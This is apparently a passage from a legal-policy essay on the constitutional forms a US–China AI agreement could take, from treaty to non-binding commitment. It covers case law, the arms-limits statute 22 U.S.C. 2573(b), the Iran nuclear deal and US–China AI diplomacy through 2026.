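The law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove defended interchangeability on mainly historical grounds in *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995). The Senate refused to approve the peace settlement after the First World War, which kept the United States out of the League of Nations. By 1945 many Americans believed that refusal had helped cause the Second World War, and the House considered a constitutional amendment to abolish the two-thirds rule. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman submitted several major post-war agreements to both houses, and a majority of the Senate accepted this. Ackerman and Golove concluded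 that interchangeability had become part of the "living Constitution", meaning that the country had settled the question through practice without amending the text.

Oona Hathaway, another law professor, extended the case in *Treaties' End* (2008). Under the treaty process, the senators who block an agreement may represent only a small share of the population, and the House has no say. Approval by both houses removes that minority veto but still prevents the president from committing the country alone. Hathaway also valued being able to approve an agreement and write it into domestic law in a single statute. She conceded that moving all treaty-making to Congress might require a constitutional amendment.

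Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, rejected interchangeability in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* (1995), arguing from the Constitution's wording and structure that the treaty clause is exclusive. If the president could always choose an easier route, the two-thirds requirement would offer no protection. History gives this objection some support. In the 1780s, American negotiators considered giving up navigation rights on the Mississippi for twenty years in return for Spanish concessions, which alarmed Virginia and other states. When the framers debated the treaty clause, they discussed making treaties still harder to approve, and few wanted to make approval generally easier.

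Ackerman and Golove replied that Tribe's position would make most of modern American diplomacy unconstitutional. That is a serious problem for a strict reading of the treaty clause, because the United States has made many binding agreements without using it. Their own account also has a weakness, because it dates the change to the 1940s and relies on the idea that the Constitution can change without a formal amendment. Other scholars accept approval by both houses for trade but want major agreements on other subjects to go to the Senate, though they have struggled to find that distinction in the Constitution's text.

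The courts have not settled the dispute. Opponents of NAFTA sued, arguing that it was void because the Senate had not approved it as a treaty. In 2001 a federal appeals court dismissed the case. It held that deciding which agreements require Senate approval as treaties is a political question, which judges leave to the elected branches. NAFTA stayed in force, but the court did not decide whether Congress had used the right procedure. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court remarked that easing trade restrictions would require action by "the Senate or the whole Congress". The remark is consistent with interchangeability, at least for trade, but it was not part of the ruling.

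Judges are unlikely to intervene, so what presidents and senators will accept matters more than which legal theory is better. They have accepted approval by both houses for trade agreements for decades, and according to the Congressional Research Service, every comprehensive US free trade agreement was approved that way. They returned to treaties for arms control after SALT I. Senators insisted on a treaty for SALT II, and presidents submitted the major nuclear and chemical weapons agreements of the following decades to the Senate under Article II. From 1991, the Senate regularly attached declarations to its consent stating that arms control agreements should go through the treaty process.

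Presidents have also been reluctant to switch routes after losing in the Senate. The clearest precedent for doing so dates from 1954, when Congress approved an agreement with Canada on the St Lawrence Seaway that the Senate had earlier rejected as a treaty. Obama did not try this with the Law of the Sea Convention, even after 34 senators had pledged to vote against it in 2012. A president who wanted both houses to approve AI limits would be wise to say so before negotiations began. If he switched after a treaty had failed, senators who might have supported the limits could oppose him to protect the Senate's role.

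The worked example combines the two subjects, since China would get chips and the United States would get limits on a technology with military uses. An administration could present it as a trade agreement, but senators who regarded the cap as arms control could answer that the chip sales were only a way to get China to accept the cap.

### Congress's powers and the worked example

A treaty may be able to cover subjects that Congress could not regulate by itself. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Great Britain, without deciding whether Congress could have passed the law otherwise. A congressional-executive agreement does not rest on the treaty power, so Congress needs its own constitutional authority for each promise.

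The easing of export controls is the simplest part of the example, because the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce with foreign nations. The cap on private training runs would rest mainly on Congress's power over commerce among the states, which has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools, partly because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity. Training a large AI model plainly is an economic activity when a company buys the chips and sells access to the result across the country. A university training a model purely for research would have a better argument that its work is not economic, but even a run at the lowest proposed cap takes sixteen H100 chips two years. Congress could argue that it cannot control a national market in computing power if it exempts some of the largest users.

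Congress could cap the Pentagon's own training runs under its powers to fund and regulate the armed forces. It could also authorise inspections of private data centres to support the cap, because the Constitution lets it pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for using its other powers. The inspections would still have to respect the constitutional limits on searches, which apply whether or not the agreement is a treaty.

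Congress therefore appears to have the power to approve every part of the example. It could also impose the cap on American companies without any agreement with China. A company could sue over the missing two-thirds vote, but even if a court agreed to hear the case and ruled that the agreement should have been a treaty, the company would still have to obey the cap unless Congress had made the cap depend on the agreement.

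## A binding agreement made by the president alone, and the law on arms limits

A president who could win neither 67 senators nor a majority in both houses might still sign a binding agreement with China alone. The Constitution does not mention these "sole executive agreements", so presidents base their power to make them on other duties it gives them. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the manual that American diplomats follow, lists four: representing the nation in foreign affairs, receiving ambassadors and recognising foreign governments, commanding the armed forces, and seeing that the government carries out the laws. The agreement must be consistent with any law Congress has passed under its own constitutional powers.

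These four sources of authority cover some parts of an AI agreement better than others. A president can set up an emergency line to Beijing because he represents the country, and he can direct how the armed forces use AI because he commands them. None of the four clearly lets him limit how much computing power a private company uses. A federal statute, 22 U.S.C. 2573(b), also restricts what he may promise about American forces and weapons.

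### The Supreme Court cases

The Court upheld a sole executive agreement in 1937, in a case about a Russian company's bank deposit in New York. The Soviet government had dissolved the company in 1918 and claimed all its property, including the deposit, which was held by the banker August Belmont. When Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet Union in 1933, the Soviet government transferred its claims against Americans to the United States, which then sought the money from Belmont's estate. A lower court rejected the claim because it thought enforcing a foreign confiscation would violate New York's public policy.

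The Supreme Court reversed that decision. In the opinion, abridged in Teaching American History's *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the majority treated the recognition and the transfer of claims as parts of one transaction. The president could complete it without the Senate, and state policy could not override it. Three justices agreed with the result but thought it unnecessary to decide whether the agreement had the same effect as a treaty. In *United States v. Pink* (1942), the Court confirmed that such agreements override conflicting state law.

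Both cases arose from the recognition of a foreign government, which is the president's decision. The United States has recognised the People's Republic of China since 1979, so the president could not rely on the recognition power to make an AI agreement.

The next case, *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), came out of the hostage crisis in Iran. Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets in November 1979, after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. Dames & Moore, an American company, said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for studies of a nuclear power plant site, and it obtained court orders tying up Iranian banks' property. Under the agreement that freed the hostages in January 1981, the United States had to cancel such orders, end the lawsuits against Iran and transfer the assets. An international tribunal would hear the claims instead.

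The Supreme Court upheld the president's actions on two separate grounds. A statute on economic emergencies allowed him to cancel the court orders and move the assets. No statute specifically allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but the Court accepted the suspension because Congress had long known that presidents settled Americans' claims against foreign governments, had created a commission to distribute the proceeds, and had not objected to this settlement. Presidents had made at least ten such settlements by executive agreement since 1952. The justices stressed that they were deciding on the narrowest ground available and did not find that the president had unlimited power to settle claims.

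A president who capped private training runs could not point to a comparable practice, because Congress has not seen decades of agreements in which presidents and a rival power limited what American companies may develop.

The Supreme Court case *American Insurance Association et al. v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned life insurance policies that Jews had bought before and during the Second World War. Germany agreed to set up a foundation with 10 billion marks to compensate victims of the Nazi era. In return, the president promised to tell American courts that the foundation should be the only remedy, and to try to persuade the states to respect it. California meanwhile required insurers to disclose the policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose their licences to operate in the state. The Court held that California's law interfered with the president's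 foreign policy and was therefore invalid.

*Garamendi* is probably the furthest the Court has gone in letting executive agreements override state law, because the agreements in that case did not expressly forbid state disclosure laws. Four justices dissented, partly for that reason. Similarly, an executive agreement on AI might override a state law that obstructed it, such as one that barred foreign inspectors from data centres. But nothing in *Garamendi* would let the president go beyond overriding state law and create a federal rule that caps what companies can do.

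Five years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Court took a narrower view. George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals so that the United States would comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The Court accepted that he had compelling reasons but held that his memorandum did not bind the states, because a president's authority must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. It said the claims-settlement cases covered a narrow set of circumstances.

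### Jackson's three categories

Judges usually assess presidential power with a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a case about steel. In 1952 Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court ruled against him by six votes to three. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Jackson (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, distinguished three situations:

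- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's authority is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and whatever Congress can delegate to him.
- **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** The president must rely on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority. Congress's inaction may in practice invite him to act.
- **The action conflicts with the will of Congress.** His power is at its "lowest ebb", because he has only his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the subject.

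Truman's order failed because Congress had already laid down other procedures for taking over private property. The successful executive agreements had stronger legal support. The power to recognize foreign governments belongs to the president, so Roosevelt did not need Congress's help. Carter had the support of a statute when he moved the Iranian assets, and Congress had a long record of accepting such agreements when the United States suspended the lawsuits. The Court did not find that any of these agreements conflicted with a federal statute.

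A president acting alone has weaker legal authority over subjects the Constitution assigns to Congress, even if Congress has said nothing. In 1953 a federal appeals court invalidated an executive agreement meant to keep foreign potatoes from being sold as food in the United States, reasoning that the power to regulate foreign commerce belongs to Congress. The Congressional Research Service cautions that this reasoning may not have been essential to the decision, because the government had also failed to follow a procedure required by statute.

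Defenders of presidential power often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. The Court has since cast doubt on the broadest reading of that phrase. In *Zivotofsky*, it accepted that the president has a unique role in communicating with foreign governments but said that Congress makes the law in foreign affairs as well as at home.

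A cap on private training runs would regulate an industry, which is ordinarily Congress's job. If Congress had passed no law on the subject, a president who promised the cap on his own would be in Jackson's zone of twilight, without the history of acceptance that supported the Iranian settlement. If Congress had passed a law allowing training above the cap, he would be trying to override it. For promises about military AI, his legal position depends largely on whether section 2573(b) applies.

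### How the State Department chooses a form

The State Department's manual lists eight factors for deciding whether an agreement should go to the Senate as a treaty. The worked example, in which the United States accepts a training cap and inspections and eases its chip controls, would raise questions under all eight.

| Factor | How it bears on the worked example |
|---|---|
| Commitments or risks affecting the whole nation | The cap would restrain a major industry, and Chinese inspectors would enter American data centres |
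| Whether the agreement is meant to affect state laws | It might be, if states had conflicting AI rules |
| Whether it can take effect without new legislation | The cap on private companies probably could not |
| Past US practice | Comprehensive trade agreements have gone to both houses, and major arms agreements mostly to the Senate |
| The preference of Congress | For arms limits, section 2573(b) calls for a treaty or a statute |
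| The formality desired | China might want a formal text before restraining its own companies |
| Duration, urgency and whether the agreement is routine or short-term | Rapid technical change favours speed, but a cap lasting several years would not be routine |
| International practice | Governments have little experience with caps on AI training |

The manual does not rank the factors. In this example most of them favour going to Congress, and the main argument for acting alone is speed. The factors would favour acting alone if the agreement only set up an emergency channel, since it would need no new legislation and would have precedents such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow.

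When the proper form for an agreement is in doubt, the department's treaty lawyers examine the question first. If they think it serious, officials consult congressional leaders and committees as appropriate, and the secretary of state decides anything the lawyers cannot resolve. Negotiators need written permission even for exploratory talks on a significant agreement. Their request must disclose whether carrying out the agreement would require a major new federal regulation, as a cap on companies almost certainly would. These rules guide the department's staff, but a president could still choose a form the staff advised against.

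### The arms limits statute

Congress has expressed its preference on arms limits in statute since 1961, when it passed the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. The act created an arms control agency and required its director to prepare policy recommendations for the president. No action under the act could oblige the United States to disarm, or to limit its forces or weapons, without a treaty or further legislation. This provision allowed Nixon to seek approval for SALT I from both houses.

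The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* records three later changes. In 1963 Congress added a provision protecting private ownership of firearms. In 1994 it rewrote the whole section, dropping the firearms provision but keeping a modified rule on arms limits. In 1998 it restored the protection for firearms and transferred the director's duties to the secretary of state. The modified rule is now section 2573(b).

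| Wording before 1994 | Wording since 1994 |
|---|---|
| "under this chapter or any other law" | "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act" |
| "obligate the United States to disarm or to reduce or to limit" | "obligate the United States to reduce or limit" |
| No phrase about how large the limit must be | "in a militarily significant manner" |
| "the treaty making power of the President under the Constitution" | The same power, "set forth in Article II, Section 2, Clause 2" |
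| "authorized by further affirmative legislation" | "authorized by the enactment of further affirmative legislation" |

Read literally, the words "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act" cover only actions taken under a statute. A president who signed an arms agreement on his own constitutional authority could argue that he was not acting under any "Act", so the restriction did not apply. The earlier phrase, "any other law", supported that argument less because the Constitution is also law.

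The statute's purpose weighs against the literal reading, under which the restriction does not cover sole executive agreements. In the Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), government lawyers said that Congress had wanted to stop presidents from making arms limitation agreements on their own. Under the literal reading, the restriction would fail to prevent much of what Congress wanted to stop. A determined president could still rely on that reading, but it is inferred from a change of wording that Congress may not have meant to have this effect.

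The Act does not define "in a militarily significant manner." The phrase presumably allows a president to accept minor restrictions without Congress, such as a promise to retire equipment that the armed forces no longer need. Before 1994, the Act made no exception for small limits.

**"The treaty-making power."** In 1972 the Justice Department pointed out that the exception covers action "pursuant to" the treaty-making power, not only treaties the Senate has approved. Its lawyers argued that because the president alone negotiates treaties, he may make temporary arrangements to protect a treaty before the Senate votes on it. The 1994 text weakens this argument a little by citing the constitutional clause that requires the Senate's consent.

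Silence from Congress does not satisfy the condition of "further affirmative legislation". Under a review law like the one for Iran, an agreement could go ahead because Congress had failed to reject it. The president could argue that the review law itself authorised the agreement, but that argument would be weak without explicit wording in the law. A review law for AI could settle the point by specifying whether an agreement that Congress reviewed and did not reject counted as authorised.

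### How two administrations read it

The Nixon administration had to interpret the statute soon after the Moscow summit of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union had promised that, until the Senate voted on the ABM Treaty and both houses of Congress voted on the Interim Agreement, they would do nothing that either text would forbid. Either country could end the promise by giving notice that it did not intend to go ahead. The promise looked like an obligation to limit arms without a treaty or a statute, and the Justice Department's lawyers admitted that someone could make a "technical argument" that it was illegal.

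They concluded that it was lawful, mainly because Nixon was asking Congress to approve the two agreements, not trying to avoid a vote. They added that international law already requires a government that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. Courts also try to read statutes so that the United States does not breach international law.

An administration that had sent an AI treaty to the Senate could use the same reasoning to promise that the Pentagon would observe the cap in the meantime. This could matter if the Senate took as long as it did with New START, 258 days. The precedent would be much less useful to a president who never intended to seek approval.

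The Justice Department also thought Nixon could stop work on the weapons concerned, because defence contracts normally let the government cancel them at its convenience and most spending laws permit spending without requiring it. It claimed that the president also had constitutional power to withhold money in matters of defence and foreign relations, although Congress restricted that practice by statute in 1974. A president could likewise cancel a Pentagon contract for a training run above the cap, but if a company trained a model with its own money, there would be no such contract to cancel.

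In 1996, Congress was considering a bill to require Senate consent for any substantive change to the ABM Treaty. The Clinton Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress could instead authorise the president to change an arms control treaty by executive agreement. The department's lawyers cited section 2573(b) of the revised statute as evidence that Congress itself regarded legislation as an alternative to a treaty.

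Their summary of the statute left out the words "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act", so they described the restriction as applying to any action that would oblige the United States to limit its arms. This is only weak evidence against the literal reading, because nobody had asked them about it. They also declined to consider how far a president could change treaty obligations without the Senate or Congress.

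A president might also argue that section 2573(b) cannot restrict him because the Constitution makes him commander-in-chief. The Justice Department noted that presidents have used that power to make important military agreements, including the armistice with Spain in 1898. But ending a war is different from limiting the country's weapons in peacetime. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and fund the armed forces, so under Jackson's framework a president's authority would be weakest if he defied the statute.

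### Applying the statute to AI

The legal database Counsel Stack lists the two Justice Department opinions and one Supreme Court case as authorities related to *22 U.S.C. § 2573*. The case, *Weinberger v. Rossi* (1982), was about hiring foreign nationals at American bases overseas. None of the three deals with AI, so the points below about training caps and military software are inferences from the statute's wording.

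A ceiling on civilian training runs probably does not limit "armaments". The Act does not define the word. The U.S. Code defines arms control as covering "armed forces and armaments of all kinds", which suggests that new types of weapon count, but they must still be armaments. Another section of the Act requires agencies to give the secretary of state information about certain expensive armaments programmes and, separately, about programmes involving "technology with potential military application". If "armaments" already included every technology with a military use, Congress would hardly have needed the second phrase.

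The words "of the United States" also suggest that the law does not cover a chatbot that a company trains and sells. They most naturally refer to the government's own weapons, and such a chatbot is neither a weapon nor government property. A lawyer could argue that "the United States" means the whole country, but would still have to explain why a general-purpose model is an armament.

The armed forces' reliance on the same commercial models makes the question harder. If the Pentagon used a company's models to analyse intelligence and plan operations, a cap that kept the company from training a better one could weaken American forces. That would help show that the cap was "militarily significant". But the statute also requires that the agreement limit forces or armaments, and a civilian product does not become an armament merely because soldiers depend on it. A limit on civilian truck production,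 for example, might also harm the army without limiting its weapons.

The answer could change if a model became part of a weapon. If the Pentagon commissioned a model to select targets for a missile, and training it required more computation than the cap allowed, the agreement would prevent the United States from building a particular kind of weapon. It would not matter that the weapon did not yet exist, since SALT I also restricted launchers that neither side had built. A cap that covered military training runs would therefore be much more likely to need a treaty or a statute than one that exempted them.

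A president who wants to act alone can order the Pentagon to obey a cap, but section 2573(b) may require him to go to Congress before making a binding promise to China that the Pentagon will do so. A promise to cap only private companies probably avoids that statute, but he might need new legislation to enforce the cap.

Section 2573(b) is less of an obstacle to promises about inspections and chips. The definition of arms control mentions inspection, but the restriction applies only to promises to "reduce or limit", so letting Chinese officials into a civilian data centre would not breach it. Nor would selling more chips to China, because that would not limit American weapons. These promises would still have to comply with the laws on searches and export controls.

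The statute may apply to some forms of a ban on AI in nuclear command but not others. The mildest form would require a human to make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not reduce the number or power of the weapons, so a president could describe it as a rule about how American forces use their weapons rather than a limit on the weapons. If those forces already required a human decision, the president could also say that the promise had no significant military effect, although it would prevent the United States from dropping that requirement later.

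A ban on any AI in the systems that detect attacks, advise commanders or transmit orders would be harder to defend in this way. It would restrict the equipment the armed forces could install, and slower warning of an attack could plainly be significant. But a warning or communications system may not count as an "armament", since it does no damage itself. The clearest case for applying section 2573(b) would be a binding ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval, because it would prohibit a type of weapon.

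Whether the statute covers non-binding promises depends on the word "obligate", which in law ordinarily means to impose a duty. A political commitment imposes no legal duty on the United States. Past practice gives some support to the reading that the statute doesn't cover such commitments. The 1996 opinion quotes a list of arms arrangements made without the Senate's approval, including an unwritten understanding with the Soviet Union to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. That understanding lasted from 1963 to 1967, when the 1961 Act was already in force.

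Another provision of the Act gives some support for a broader meaning. It requires an assessment of how well other nations keep "obligations undertaken in" arms control "agreements or commitments", and it names the Missile Technology Control Regime as an example. The regime is a set of export guidelines that its members do not regard as legally binding, so Congress seems to have used "obligations" loosely there. But that provision is about reporting on foreign governments, and it is a weak basis for stopping a president from making a non-binding promise. On the narrower, more natural reading, the president could promise Beijing that the Pentagon would stay below a training cap without asking Congress, as long as both governments understood that the promise had no legal force.

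## A political commitment with no legal force

A president who wants to make Beijing a promise without creating a legal duty has to show that intention in the wording, because a text can be binding whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that Qatar and Bahrain had bound themselves through the signed minutes of a meeting between their foreign ministers. Bahrain's minister said he had meant only to record a political understanding, but the court gave more weight to the minutes, which listed commitments both governments had accepted.

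### How drafters keep a text non-binding

The State Department advises American officials to avoid the vocabulary of treaties when they write a non-binding text. The usual substitutions are these:

| Binding agreement | Non-binding text |
|---|---|
| "Parties" | "Participants" |
| "shall", "agree", "undertake" | "should", "intend", "expect" |
| "Article 1" | "Section 1" or "Paragraph 1" |
| "enters into force" | "becomes operative" |
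| "terminate", "withdraw" | "discontinue" |

In a binding version of the worked example, each party "shall prohibit" training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas in a non-binding version the participants "intend to prevent" them. Drafters can also add a disclaimer of legal force. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, accepted principles on borders and human rights, and stated that the text was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty.

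A document's verbs are a better guide than its title to whether it is binding. British officials generally use "memorandum of understanding" for non-binding texts, but the United States has treated many documents with that title as binding.

A political commitment needs no vote in Congress because the Constitution requires consent only for legal obligations. Congress can still hinder diplomacy by restricting its funding. In 2011 it barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending funds on bilateral activities with China. The office hosted Chinese officials that May anyway, at a cost of about $3,500. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the science office had broken the law, while the Justice Department argued that Congress could not use funding to stop the president's chosen representatives from conducting diplomacy. Congress has since renewed versions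 of the ban, which could affect who represents the United States in AI talks.

### Two earlier promises between Washington and Beijing

A non-binding promise lasts as long as each side thinks keeping it is better than breaking it, usually because the other side would retaliate or abandon its own commitments. The United States and China have made such promises to each other before.

In a August 1982 communiqué with China, the United States stated that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed the level of recent years and that it intended to reduce them gradually. The State Department's legal adviser told senators that the communiqué was not an international agreement and imposed no legal obligations. Ten years later, George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. His administration said the sale was consistent with the communiqué. China protested that it was a violation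 but had no legal forum in which to settle the question.

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage. They also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline. The following year the security firm FireEye found that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the promise. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The AI understandings of 2026 similarly include a dialogue and an incident channel, but the 2015 text contained a clearer prohibition than anything the two governments have published on AI.

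### What the executive branch must report

Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway studied the growth of non-binding agreements using two new databases containing more than three thousand of them. They distinguish joint statements and communiqués from formal non-binding agreements, which look much like treaties and often come from individual agencies.

The Case-Zablocki Act, as extended in 2023, requires the State Department to report monthly to congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees on binding agreements and "qualifying" non-binding instruments. The report must include the text of each one and explain the legal authority for it. The department must also publish most unclassified texts, normally within about four months.

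A non-binding instrument must be reported to Congress if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. It must also be reported if the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing, so members of the party opposing the president can always trigger the requirement. But the report comes after the promise is made, and the Act does not delay the promise or give Congress a vote on it.

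The word "instrument" also suggests a written text. Officials have long had to put binding oral agreements into writing for Congress, but it is less clear that they must do so for a nonbinding understanding that two leaders reach in conversation.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which ran to 159 pages with its annexes, shows how detailed a political commitment can be. Iran concluded it in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. It would run only about 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, and it would admit international inspectors. In return, the other participants would lift sanctions related to the nuclear programme.

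Nobody signed the Iran deal. In a letter to Representative Mike Pompeo that November, the State Department called it a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. The department argued that the deal's success would depend on verification and on Iran knowing that the United States could reimpose sanctions.

John Kerry, by then secretary of state, gave a blunter reason for avoiding a treaty when a congressman asked him about it in July 2015: "you can't pass a treaty anymore." The form also suited Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, who argued that parliamentary approval would turn Iran's voluntary measures into legal obligations.

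On 9 March 2015, before negotiators had finished the plan, 47 Republican senators signed an open letter to Iran's leaders that Tom Cotton of Arkansas had organised. They warned that they would regard any deal without Congress's approval as a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that revoking it would be a blatant violation of international law. An executive agreement does bind a country internationally, but the deal Zarif accepted four months later was only a political commitment, so it gave Iran less legal protection than the agreement the senators had described.

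The negotiators partly made up for the deal's lack of legal force through the United Nations. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously on 20 July and arranged to lift its earlier sanctions. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, those sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the United States could restore the sanctions without persuading Russia or China. This procedure was legally binding. It protected the governments that had given up sanctions, but Iran had nothing comparable to use against the United States.

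Congress reviewed the deal and did not block it. Iran then shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and disabled the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. Inspectors confirmed these steps in January 2016, and the United States and the other participants then lifted the sanctions.

The United States kept its side of the Iran nuclear deal largely by waiving sanctions. Congress had imposed many of them by statute but let the president suspend them for 120 or 180 days at a time. Obama could therefore provide the relief without a new law, and his successor could end it by declining to sign the next waiver. Donald Trump renewed the waivers until January 2018, then announced on 8 May that the United States was leaving the deal, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He restored the sanctions in two stages over the following six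 months.

Some lawyers argued that the Security Council's resolution had made parts of the deal binding, but no court or international body stopped the United States from leaving. Iran observed the limits for about another year, began exceeding them in 2019, and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by April 2021.

Loosening export controls on the chips in the worked example would resemble the sanctions relief, since one president could do it quickly and the next could reverse it just as quickly.

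### The US–China record on AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their representatives met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the governments issued separate summaries instead of a joint statement. American officials complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials about restrictions on chips.

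Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's official summary made the same point. The wording included no promise of specific action. The United States also gave up little by agreeing, because the Biden administration had already adopted the same rule for American forces in its 2022 review of nuclear policy.

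Trump visited Xi in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days earlier, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) had reported "consensus" on several issues, but Geopolitechs noted after the Chinese announcement that the White House had not formally announced an AI dialogue. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

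The two governments' accounts of the summit differed on more than AI. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, writes that the White House presented a set of deals while Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship, and calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". A binding agreement normally has one agreed text, which would have made it harder for the two governments to describe the outcome so differently.

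**September 2026, Washington.** Bessent pressed for an alert system during trade talks on the weekend before Xi's state visit, and by the end of the visit the leaders had agreed to create one. The American announcement came in a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both:

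| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agree on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

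"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own text, and so did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference probably has no practical effect on a dialogue, but a disagreement over which technology a binding cap covered could be serious.

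Both governments used the verb "agree", which State Department drafters try to avoid in non-binding texts. The verb is weak evidence that they intended to be bound, because there was no common text and neither government specified what it had to do. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what notice each side would give. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

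The governments also planned to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Its legal status will depend on its wording, which neither government had released. If the memorandum is non-binding and the Pentagon concludes it under its own authorities, the State Department will not have to report it to Congress.

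Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the understanding in two ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not.

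The Chinese account does not settle which is right. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's risks and ensure that the technology "always remains under human control". Elsewhere it lists a plan that the two sides agreed to draw up, but it mentions no joint commitment on military AI. The public basis for the Shenzhen understanding is therefore one American official's description of a conversation.

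Trump's own account was even looser. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

### Has the dialogue met?

Whether the two countries have already met on AI depends on what counts as a meeting. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during the trade talks before the September summit, and China's Commerce Ministry called those discussions the two countries' first dialogue on AI. This would explain why both governments wrote of the "next" exchange when they announced the new forum.

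On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the forum would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the China–US AI dialogue mechanism hold its first meeting?"). By 17 November the governments had still not announced a separate date or said publicly who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

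Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a session of the dialogue there. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next round as scheduled for November. No one has publicly confirmed that it took place.

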